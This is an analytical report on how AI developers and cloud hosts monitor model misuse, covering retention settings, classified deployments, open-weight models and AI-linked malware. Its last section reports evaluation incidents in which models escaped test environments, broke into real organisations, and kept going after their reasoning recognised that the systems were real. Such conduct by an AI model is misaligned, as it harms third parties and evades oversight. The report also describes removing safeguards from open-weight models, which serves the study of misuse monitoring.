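### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works best when the customer is the victim. A company whose API key has been stolen wants to know, and can cancel the key within minutes. Alerts should also work against most dishonest employees, since large companies have monitored staff for insider risk for years and their security teams have no reason to protect a junior employee.

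It works less well if the dishonest employee belongs to the security team. An administrator who controls the storage might see the alert first and be able to delete the conversations that triggered it. The developer would presumably notice if a customer's store were empty, but it would have more trouble noticing a few missing conversations. To catch those, it could save a short code computed from each conversation passing through and later check the store against the codes. The announcements describe no such check.

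If the customer itself is the culprit, for example a front for a fraud ring that got through the vetting, its alert will warn the criminals that they have been noticed, and only the developer's own alert can help. OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone, but it will then sometimes cut off an innocent customer. If it asks for an explanation first, it is relying on the suspect. It could instead move the customer to Safety Retention, which allows OpenAI staff to read flagged conversations, but this requires written notice in advance.

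Anthropic's position is less clear. Turow said the customer can decide how to respond, but did not say what Anthropic would do with its own alert if the customer did nothing. Anthropic does, however, reserve the right to withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement in response to misuse.

Vetting should make criminal customers rare, but their cases are the least likely to reach the developer in any detail. A developer that relied on customers' reports would therefore underestimate how many such cases there were.

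### Measuring errors without reading conversations

When OpenAI previewed PSP, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had explained little about false alarms. Customers can appeal and send supporting material, but appeals are a biased sample because a customer wrongly cut off will complain, while one that finds real misuse has little reason to write in.

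A better measure would be to have the customer's reviewer mark every alert as real, false or undecided, and send only that mark to the developer. The mark would reveal nothing about the conversation beyond what the alert already did. This depends on careful and honest reviewers, and a customer that is itself misusing the model could mark every alert as false.

Missed cases are harder to count, because nobody receives an alert about them. With a customer's consent, the developer could open an account in the customer's environment and have its own testers carry out known attacks over several weeks. The share that raised an alert would directly measure detection, and the developer would read only its own testers' conversations. The result would probably overstate how well the system detects attacks the testers hadn't thought of.

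The customer's staff could also read a random sample of the conversations that raised no alert. If one in 10,000 involved misuse, they would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find a single case, which is more than most security teams would agree to. An automated reviewer could read that many, perhaps a slower and more capable model than the one doing the routine scans. OpenAI's practice of keeping a sample of requests under Private Retention might allow something like this. The results would depend on the second model's judgement and would leave out any pattern of misuse that neither model recognised.

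## What can a developer see when its model runs on someone else's computers?

When a cloud company runs a model, the conversations may never reach the developer. How much the developer can see depends on the cloud company's terms, which differ between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sometimes for the same model. The developer usually sees even less when the model runs on a customer's private network.

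### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers through its Amazon Bedrock service. It runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

Until June 2026, Anthropic could learn very little about how customers used its models on Amazon Bedrock. The 3 June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. Classifiers labeled harmful text with a type of harm and a confidence level, and AWS used the labels to look for repeated violations. Nobody read the text, and AWS did not store it. AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers, so Anthropic might have learned that malware requests were rising among Bedrock customers, but it could not have read the requests.

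On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 with its 30-day retention rule. AWS needed a way for customers to consent, so it introduced retention modes, ordered from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | AWS stores no prompts or responses and shares none |
| default | The model's own policy applies. AWS may keep text to prevent abuse but does not send it to the developer |
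| aws_review | AWS may keep text and its staff may review it, but AWS does not send it to the developer |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | In June, AWS could send text to the developer. It now treats this mode like aws_review |

Customers choose a mode for a whole account in one region or for a single project, and the project's setting takes priority. The value inherit leaves the choice to the broader setting. The mode sets only the maximum retention the customer permits. Each model's allowed_modes list contains every mode that meets its requirements. If a customer who chose "none" sends a request to Fable 5, Bedrock returns an error, because Fable 5 requires at least aws_review. If a customer who chose aws_review uses Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, because that model accepts "none". Agreeing to review therefore creates a record only with models that require one.

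The June version of AWS's *Data retention* said that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only the provider_data_share setting, and that AWS would share prompts and responses with Anthropic for up to 30 days. AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". Customers had chosen Bedrock partly because their data stayed inside that boundary, and Securosis, a security research firm, complained that the service was no longer neutral. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that access lasted only three days, because Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models to comply with a US export control directive.

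The arrangement had changed by the time Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock. *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 8 September that AWS was using a new mode, aws_review. In October, AWS stated in its European Sovereign Cloud documentation that it keeps Fable conversations inside its own boundary for up to 30 days, that its staff may review them, and that it does not share them with Anthropic. In late November, AWS set out the same rule for its standard regions and added Fable 5.2 to the models covered. It also stated that Bedrock does not currently support sharing content with developers under any mode.

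The two later versions differ on who can get zero data retention for these models. AWS tells European customers that Anthropic manages eligibility, while in the standard regions AWS grants zero retention to customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The European copy is a month older, so the rules may not differ by region.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic ever received many Bedrock conversations. Anthropic already said in a July version of its retention page that the retained data stays in AWS.

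### What Anthropic loses when Amazon does the monitoring

Anthropic introduced its retention rule for cross-session detection, which Amazon now does on Bedrock. AWS said in early November that it keeps all Fable traffic for automated checks and that its staff may review what classifiers flag. For OpenAI's proprietary models, it keeps only flagged traffic. Eligible customers have zero retention on Fable until 31 December 2026.

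If the fraudster in the pensioner's case had used Fable 5 through Bedrock, his request would have stayed in a log for 30 days. An AWS reviewer might have read it and would have known exactly which model answered. The finding would still have to reach Anthropic, and AWS's current documentation describes no channel for this. The sentence about sharing classifier metrics was there on 3 June but is missing from the November version. The companies' contracts are not public, so they may well have a private arrangement, and Anthropic would presumably hear about a serious case. It is much less certain that it would hear about an ordinary fraud.

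Amazon may be a better monitor than Anthropic in some respects. If a thief uses a company's stolen cloud credentials to rent servers and query Claude, Amazon can see both. But it can't see what the same person does with Claude elsewhere. If someone split the invented 20-question project between Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, each company would see about seven questions. That would raise a one-in-a-million suspicion to only about one in 460.

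Older models leave even less for a developer to see. AWS now lists Opus 4.8 as a model whose text it never keeps. In June, AWS listed it as a model whose data it retained. That entry may have been a mistake, because according to both versions of the list, nothing changed for Claude models released before Fable 5.

### Microsoft and Google

The position for Claude on Microsoft's cloud is nearly the reverse. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Anthropic remains the data processor for Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, even when the customer chooses to run it on Microsoft's Azure servers. Automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust and safety staff to review.

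Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself and keeps the data within its boundary. It analyses the text for harmful content and patterns of misuse, with staff involved, and its managed customers can apply to change this monitoring. For many other models it serves through an API, Microsoft acts as the data processor and does not share prompts or outputs. OpenAI would therefore normally not see a flagged GPT conversation on Azure, although Anthropic may see a flagged Claude conversation there.

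Some customers avoid Foundry, the route that Anthropic can see. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how it handles the data. It also quotes a German engineer who expects OpenAI's models on Azure to get approval much more easily. Their objections were partly about location, because Foundry had no European data zone for Claude. Still, customers with the most sensitive work have a reason to choose the hosts from which the developer learns least.

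Google applies different rules to its own models than to those of other developers. For most Gemini models, Google Cloud logs prompts only when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and may keep them for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than accepting the online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. Google therefore has an incomplete view of how Gemini is used, even on its own computers.

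The rule is stricter for other developers' models that Google designates as "Advanced AI", including Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's Astra and Sol. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. Recent Opus and Sonnet models fall under the rule only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

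Google's documentation appears to conflict with Anthropic's. As late as 23 November, Google wrote that customers who want Fable 5 must enable sharing of their data with Anthropic, while Anthropic wrote in July that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software runs inside Google's cloud and sends out only results, but neither company explains it that way. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* leaves data handling on this platform to Google.

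OpenAI decides which of Google's customers can use OpenAI's flagship models with zero data retention. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google submits each request for zero retention to OpenAI, and an approval for OpenAI's own API does not count. Once OpenAI agrees, Google keeps only operational and billing data, such as token counts. Approving a request does not let OpenAI see what the customer does.

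| Model and platform | Who checks for misuse | Does the developer get the conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes. Anthropic handles retained data as it does on its own API |
| Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google, with automated tools from Anthropic as well | Unclear, because the two companies' pages disagree |
| Fable 5 on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes, at least flagged content |
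| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Amazon | No |
| OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | Google, with automated tools from OpenAI as well | Google does not specify |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | No |

Amazon sells Claude in both of the first two ways, so a customer's choice of product determines whether Anthropic or Amazon holds the record of its use, even when the model is the same.

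The company that builds the application may be best placed to see how the model is used on all these routes. Google Cloud advises customers who use Claude to turn on their own 30-day log so they can track misuse by their users, but the advice does not require them to tell Anthropic what they find.

### A statistic that covers only the developer's own services

This division affects the figures that developers publish. Anthropic reports that it sent 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) between January and June 2026. Hash matching, which compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 of them. A classifier that looks for new images produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned offences such as grooming. (These categories add up to 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the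 remaining 254.)

Anthropic says this detection runs on its "first-party services". If someone uploads an abuse image to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's system may detect it, and Amazon may report it to NCMEC. That report would count towards Amazon's total. Likewise, Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million banned accounts presumably leaves out people whom Amazon suspended for misusing Claude.

The missing part may be small, since someone who wants to upload such images probably uses a consumer app, not a corporate cloud account, although many consumer apps are built on Bedrock. But the gap makes trends in Anthropic's reports hard to interpret. Suppose people upload 1,000 abuse images a month to Claude, and Anthropic's own services receive 800 of them and detect every one. If customers then move to the cloud platforms and the 800 falls to 600 while the total stays the same, Anthropic's reports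 drop by a quarter only because people are using Claude elsewhere, so the drop would not be evidence of less abuse in a safety argument.

NCMEC receives reports from both companies, so it could in principle add them up if Amazon's reports identify the model. AWS does not say whether they do.

### Private hosting

Some customers don't want any cloud company to handle their data. Google sells Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware that customers can install on their own premises, including an air-gapped version with no connection to the internet. Mistral and Cohere license models that businesses run on their own servers.

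With a connected installation, the vendor may still receive error reports and counts of requests for billing. With an air-gapped one, it receives no data unless someone physically carries it out. The vendor knows who the customer is and how much hardware the customer has, which puts a rough upper limit on how heavily the customer can use the model. It may also learn something from support calls. The customer holds all other records of use, and the vendor is likely to learn of misuse only if the customer reports it.

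The argument that ZDR customers are low risk applies even more strongly here, since a lone criminal will find it much easier to open an API account than to buy an air-gapped installation. The risk is harder to dismiss when the vendor is worried about the customer's own policy.

### Classified government networks

A 2026 legal dispute produced unusually good evidence about this case. Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

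According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, the department has used dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. A limited monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the models, and its usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that it can't enforce technologically.

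In a filing that Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) summarised in April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into deployed models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch". It had an obvious interest in saying so, since the government feared that it might sabotage its models. But the government had based its risk assessment on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, and it retreated from that claim in court. Both sides now accept that Anthropic lacked access, and their agreement is stronger evidence than a company's own description of its monitoring because the government had every reason to dispute the point.

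The blind spot covers important work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Claude was extensively deployed for tasks such as intelligence analysis, and that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. If an analyst used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably find out from a journalist or a whistleblower, if at all.

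According to the court record, Anthropic's government customers had given it only positive reports about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over usage restrictions. The one problem the government's lawyers kept raising was from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic heard about it and worked with its partners to fix it. Customers complain when a refusal gets in their way, but a user whom Claude helped with something it should have refused has no reason to report it, so a developer can learn very little about this kind of failure from satisfied customers.

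OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified deployment at the end of February and claimed it would be able to see much more. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI commits to a cloud-only deployment with safeguards that it runs itself. It expects to verify independently that the department respects OpenAI's limits, partly by running and updating classifiers. Engineers with security clearance work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI excluded edge devices (computers in the field) because a model there might direct a weapon.

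If this works as described, a developer can still see some of how its model is used in secret work, provided the architecture allows it. But OpenAI wrote this when it signed the deal, and the arrangement was still a plan. The contract passages it published cover what the department may do and contain nothing about OpenAI's access to logs. Classifiers may also struggle to detect violations of the most important limits, because a request to find links between phone numbers looks much the same whether or not the surveillance behind it is lawful. Cleared staff who found a violation might not be able to describe it to the uncleared colleagues who maintain the company's safety argument.

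### Which checks travel with the model

The court order lists three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, real-time safeguards, and the usage policy. Training carries over best to a customer's own computers, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will refuse them even on an air-gapped server, without the customer sending anything back. But refusals can fail, and the developer will not find out when they do. A customer that holds the weights in a form it can modify can train the refusals away. Testing before deployment also carries over well, since the customer can repeat it on its own network, as Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court.

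A developer can also ship a classifier with the model to block requests or alert the customer's security staff. Claude Gov's monitor does less, since it scores prompts but neither blocks them nor reports them to Anthropic. A shipped classifier goes out of date, too. When a developer discovers a new jailbreak in its own traffic, it can update the filter on its own API within hours, but an isolated network stays exposed until someone brings in the update. The developer cannot check whether the customer has installed it.

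When a model runs on a customer's computers, the developer relies on the customer's promise to follow the usage policy. A contract can also give the developer or an outside auditor the right to inspect the customer's records. These audits are useful only if the customer keeps logs and the auditor has permission to read them, which requires a security clearance on a classified network. They also cover only a sample of the model's use, long after it happened.

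A simpler arrangement would be for the customer to send the developer a few totals every quarter, such as the number of requests, the share with a high risk score and the number of cases its own staff confirmed as misuse. Claude Gov already produces the scores. Even totals may be sensitive on a classified network, though, because they reveal how heavily an agency relies on the model. Like alerts, they would also be a weak check on a customer that is itself breaking the rules.

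When a model runs on someone else's computers, its developer can't use the measures that depend on operating the service. It can't suspend accounts, compare one customer's requests with another's, or search old conversations once it learns what to look for. On Bedrock, Amazon can do all of these things for Fable 5, going back 30 days. On an isolated network, only the customer can, and only for its own use.

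## What can anyone see once a model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no record of what people do with their copies and, unlike a vendor that installs a model on an isolated government network, usually doesn't know who has them. Outsiders can still get some evidence from download counts, hosting companies' records, internet scans, malware samples and images reported to hotlines. This evidence shows a fair amount about which models are popular but very little about how often people use them to cause harm.

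### What a developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper points out that when a developer releases a model's weights, it loses its view of misuse and its control over who has access. It also permanently loses the ability to improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge and to withdraw the model. If the fraudster in the pensioner's case runs an open-weight model on his laptop, the only record of his request is on the laptop, and there is no account for the developer to close.

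Developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but anyone who already had the old files could keep using them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Developers can still use field evidence about such a model to improve the next one and warn current users.

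Downloaded copies also change. Users can switch off any filters that run alongside the model and train away its refusals. Some researchers have designed models to resist such training, but Casper and colleagues report that the best of these withstood other teams' attacks for only several hundred training steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

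Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to modify one themselves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else. (Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote this framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.) The upload may have a new name, so an investigator who seizes a fraudster's laptop might find a modified version that the original developer has never heard of.

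Modifying a model can also make it less safe by accident. Research cited in the same framework found that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A clinic that trains an open-weight model on its own letters could cause this without knowing. It has no particular reason to test for the change, and nobody else is in a position to notice.

### Counting downloads and modified copies

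Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing models, publishes a download count for each one. The count is a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file every night, while a company may download it once and serve it to a million customers. Casper and colleagues use the counts only to identify the ten most widely adopted model families of 2025, which is reasonable, because a ranking can be roughly right even when the individual counts are far off.

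Counts of modified copies are more informative. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards. This shows that people want unrestricted models and that refusals do not last long after release. The count doesn't show how people use these models, because novelists and security testers also want models that don't refuse, and criminals who modify a model for themselves have no reason to upload it.

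An uploader may not say which model a copy came from. Researchers can sometimes work this out by comparing the weights, a technique called heritage inference. It works best on straightforward descendants. Casper and colleagues list cases that current methods handle badly, such as models made by merging several others or trained to imitate another model's answers. Scale is also a problem, since comparing every pair among 2,000 models takes about 2 million comparisons, and Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models a day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, concludes that mapping the open-weight ecosystem thoroughly would require large-scale projects.

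Developers can instead try to mark the model in advance. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, and a user can replace that software. Others are part of the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which common modifications, including quantization, made them undetectable. Quantization compresses the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Most people who run models at home use compressed versions, so a watermark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

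Few developers report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tools for tracing copies in the technical reports for the ten most-downloaded model families and several image and video models often used for deepfakes. They caution that developers may use a technique without reporting it.

### Usage on commercial hosts

Many people who use open-weight models never download them. They pay a company that runs the model on its own servers and can monitor its customers much as Amazon does on Bedrock. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats monitoring by these companies as one of the main remaining ways to control misuse.

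Hosts probably see a larger share of the use of the most capable open-weight models than of smaller ones. The largest models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, so paying for access is often easier than setting one up at home. A well-funded group can still rent bare servers and install the model itself. The cloud company then knows who is paying and for how many machines, but it normally has no reason to see the conversations.

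A developer may also host its own open-weight models. Z.AI, for example, sells access to its GLM models. The developer's logs can reveal kinds of misuse that are probably happening elsewhere too. But they are a biased sample, because someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model has good reason to avoid the one company that has both the logs and a strong interest in reading them.

A developer can learn more from this source by delaying the release of the weights. According to the framework, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While the model is available only through the API, the developer can watch real users and still decide against releasing the weights. But those users have the model with its safeguards in place, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about what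 other people will do with a modified copy a year later.

### Scanning for exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. By default, only the machine running it can reach the model, but an owner can open it to the whole internet by changing a setting, often without requiring a password. Security researchers can find these exposed machines by scanning internet addresses. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports the largest scan so far, conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys. It found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30 percent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

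The total overstates the number of permanent servers, because more than a third of the hosts appeared only once. SentinelLABS found that about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity.

Scans are good at showing which models people run. Llama from Meta, Qwen2 from Alibaba and Gemma2 from Google ranked first, second and third whether the researchers counted hosts, observations or days. Compressed 4-bit versions made up 72 percent of the formats they saw. SentinelLABS notes that thousands of homes and small companies are responsible for these servers, but they all depend on a few developers. This is a problem for field evidence because those developers, whose decisions matter most, receive none of the data.

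The researchers could also see some settings. Just over 48 percent of hosts advertised tool-calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software. At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, ran standard instructions telling the model to drop its restrictions. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could read only the instructions that a server revealed when queried. The count would also miss models that someone had already trained not to refuse, since they wouldn't need such instructions.

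A scan of this kind does not record what people ask the models. It may find a server that runs Llama with tools enabled, but it cannot show whether the owner uses it to sort invoices or to impersonate a bank in messages to pensioners. It also misses everyone who leaves Ollama on its default setting, which probably includes most careful criminals. The results are therefore better evidence of careless server setup than of misuse.

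Exposed servers can also mislead investigators. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can send work to a stranger's server for free, and investigators would then trace the activity to the stranger. For nearly a fifth of hosts, the researchers could not determine the type of network, let alone the owner.

Scans for exposed servers give very different totals. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* compares about 25,000 exposed servers in April 2026 with the 1,139 that the security company Cisco Talos found in September 2025, and treats the difference as 22-fold growth. But SentinelLABS's scan, which also covered September 2025, found about 150 times as many servers as Cisco's. Most of the apparent growth probably comes from differences in method. A one-day scan misses machines that are offline that day, while a scan over many months counts every machine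 that appears during that time. Measuring a trend would require the same team to repeat the same scan.

### LameHug and PromptLock

Security companies and government teams routinely examine malicious software and sometimes find that a language model was involved, as in two cases from the summer of 2025.

On 10 July, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails. According to The Hacker News (2025), the emails came from compromised accounts, impersonated ministry officials and targeted government authorities. The attachment looked like a ministry document but contained a program that steals information. A week later, CERT-UA published an advisory on the program, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

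LameHug sent written instructions to a language model and used the commands that came back. CERT-UA could identify the model from the program itself. Its advisory, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, names Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which ran through Hugging Face's API. Identifying the attackers was harder, and CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with only medium confidence. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, attributes it to APT28 without giving a confidence level.

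Alibaba had no part in this discovery and no records of its own to search, because the requests went to Hugging Face. Hugging Face ran the model, so it could at least have looked for the accounts involved. But a request for routine system commands looks like one any administrator might send, so a filter that checks one request at a time would probably have let it through. The attack was discovered because people reported a strange email, as they might have reported any phishing attempt. Analysts learned that a language model was involved only when they opened the program.

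In late August, the security company ESET found samples of PromptLock on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET (2025) announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). The code contained the prompts and showed that the model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, running through Ollama. ESET had not seen PromptLock in any actual attack and thought it was a proof of concept.

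PromptLock was an experiment by researchers at New York University, who built it to show that a language model could carry out a ransomware attack by itself and called it Ransomware 3.0. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal. The researchers contacted ESET, which added a correction to its post on 3 September. Some of the press had already dropped ESET's caveat. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* describes the original claim as a discovery "in the wild".

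The traces in the code were enough to identify the model in both cases, but in the PromptLock case they did not reliably show who wrote the program or why. ESET learned this only because the program's authors came forward, which criminals would not do. Anyone counting AI incidents that week could easily have included PromptLock by mistake. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, however, notes that the software had caused no actual harm.

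Both programs were also unusually easy to trace to a model because they contacted one while running, so they had to contain its name and the instructions for it. An attacker can instead ask an open-weight model to write a program in advance and distribute only the finished program, which normally contains neither. Suppose open-weight models helped write 100 malicious programs, 5 of which contact the model while running, and analysts find 60 percent of all malicious programs. Analysts would then have 60 of the programs but could trace only about three to a model. These numbers are invented, but the traceable share could be small even when security companies are very good at finding malware.

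Google's threat analysts have since seen attackers in real operations use programs that call language models, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Known cases will therefore probably increase, partly because analysts now know to look for prompts in the code.

### Reports of abusive images

The public reports images of child sexual abuse to hotlines, which work to get the images removed. Casper and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, among their sources for the finding that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. This is perhaps the strongest field evidence of harm from open weights, because it concerns actual crimes rather than possible misuse.

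A developer that runs its own service can detect an abusive image when a user uploads it, as Anthropic does. With an open-weight image model, nobody checks an image until it appears somewhere that another person can see and report it. Images that the maker keeps or shares only within a closed group may never reach a hotline. A reported image often doesn't show which model produced it, since the user can turn off any marking. The hotline can therefore establish that the problem is serious and roughly which kind of tool is behind it, but the developer of a particular model could still plausibly deny that its model is much involved.

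### What outsiders gain

Publishing a model's weights means losing the developer's logs, but it lets researchers study the model in ways that an API doesn't allow. They can examine its internal workings, check the developer's claims, and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research on DeepSeek-R1 that its open release made possible, and AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Researchers can also repeat their tests on a downloaded copy, which stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw the model behind its API.

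When a model's weights are public, the developer learns less about how people use it, but everyone else can learn more about what it will do when tested. How much this helps depends on whether enough skilled people test it. A popular model will attract them, but most of the thousands of modified copies will not, even though users may be running those copies.

Privacy is the other main advantage. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no patient records to anyone, so it does not need to trust a vendor's retention policy or monitoring software. Any method that let developers look into private copies would remove this privacy for hospitals as well as fraudsters. Supporters of open release can fairly argue that most people who want privacy have legitimate reasons, as the hospital does.

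### The argument from added risk

The most important defence of open release is that, although people will misuse the models and the developer will not see it, only the added risk matters. Added risk is the harm that would not have happened without the release. Criminals can already use search engines and older models, and they can learn from each other. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing each new model with existing tools and closed models, and considers the added risk minimal if the new model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

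The right question to ask before a release is how much harm the model would add, and that question also changes how to read the field evidence. In the LameHug case, attackers used an open-weight model, but a state hacking group could almost certainly have stolen the same files without one. Many similar cases would show that open-weight models are popular with attackers, but might not show much added harm. Added harm is much easier to believe for synthetic abuse images, because they were far harder to make in quantity before image models existed.

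How much an open-weight release adds depends on what it is compared with. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Those models were roughly four and seven months older. Anyone could already buy these abilities from Anthropic, but usually through a service that checked their requests and could close their accounts. GLM-5.2 gave people similar abilities without the checks, and AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46, compared with $85 for either Claude model. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and it tested only hacking skills. Closed models are a fair comparison only to the extent that their monitoring fails to stop people, which may well happen quite often with customers who have zero data retention, or thieves using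 their accounts.

The baseline also moves, because each open-weight model, once released, becomes one of the existing tools against which developers compare the next one. Suppose each release increases some risk by 5 percent, which seems tolerable. After ten releases by different developers, the risk is 63 percent higher than at the start. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

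The traces described above also can't be used to measure added risk, because they record harms that involved a model but not what the same people would have done without it. Experiments can sometimes show this by giving one group the model and another only the internet, and tests of the worst a modified model can do help set an upper limit on added risk before release. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Casper and colleagues, who favour a mix of open and closed development, also consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

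## Do developers notice incidents when they do hold the logs?

The gaps described so far exist because the developer does not have the records. In three incidents in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were running their own models for their own purposes, so no privacy contract, cloud company or download kept the records from them. The companies still took between nine days and about three months to find out what had happened.

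None of the three cases arose from customer use. In the first, Claude models were taking hacking tests in an environment run by an outside firm, Irregular. The machines should have had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

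In the second case, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the third case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

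| | Anthropic's hacking tests | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Tests on a partner's systems | Tests on OpenAI's systems | Internal OpenAI evaluation |
| When it happened | Earliest in April 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a review prompted partly by the Hugging Face case |
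| When the developer knew | 24 July | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When the developer told those affected | From 27 July | 20 July | 10 September |
| When the public knew | 30 July | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's part | Late September |
| Delay before the developer knew | About three months for the earliest | 9 days from the start | Up to 54 days |
| Further delay before it told them | 3 days | None | At least 29 days |

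### Six runs among 141,006

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had been involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, all of which it had identified by the end of the next day. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

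Anyone who had read the transcripts would have known that something was wrong. In each of those four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it continued anyway. In another run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation and published the package.

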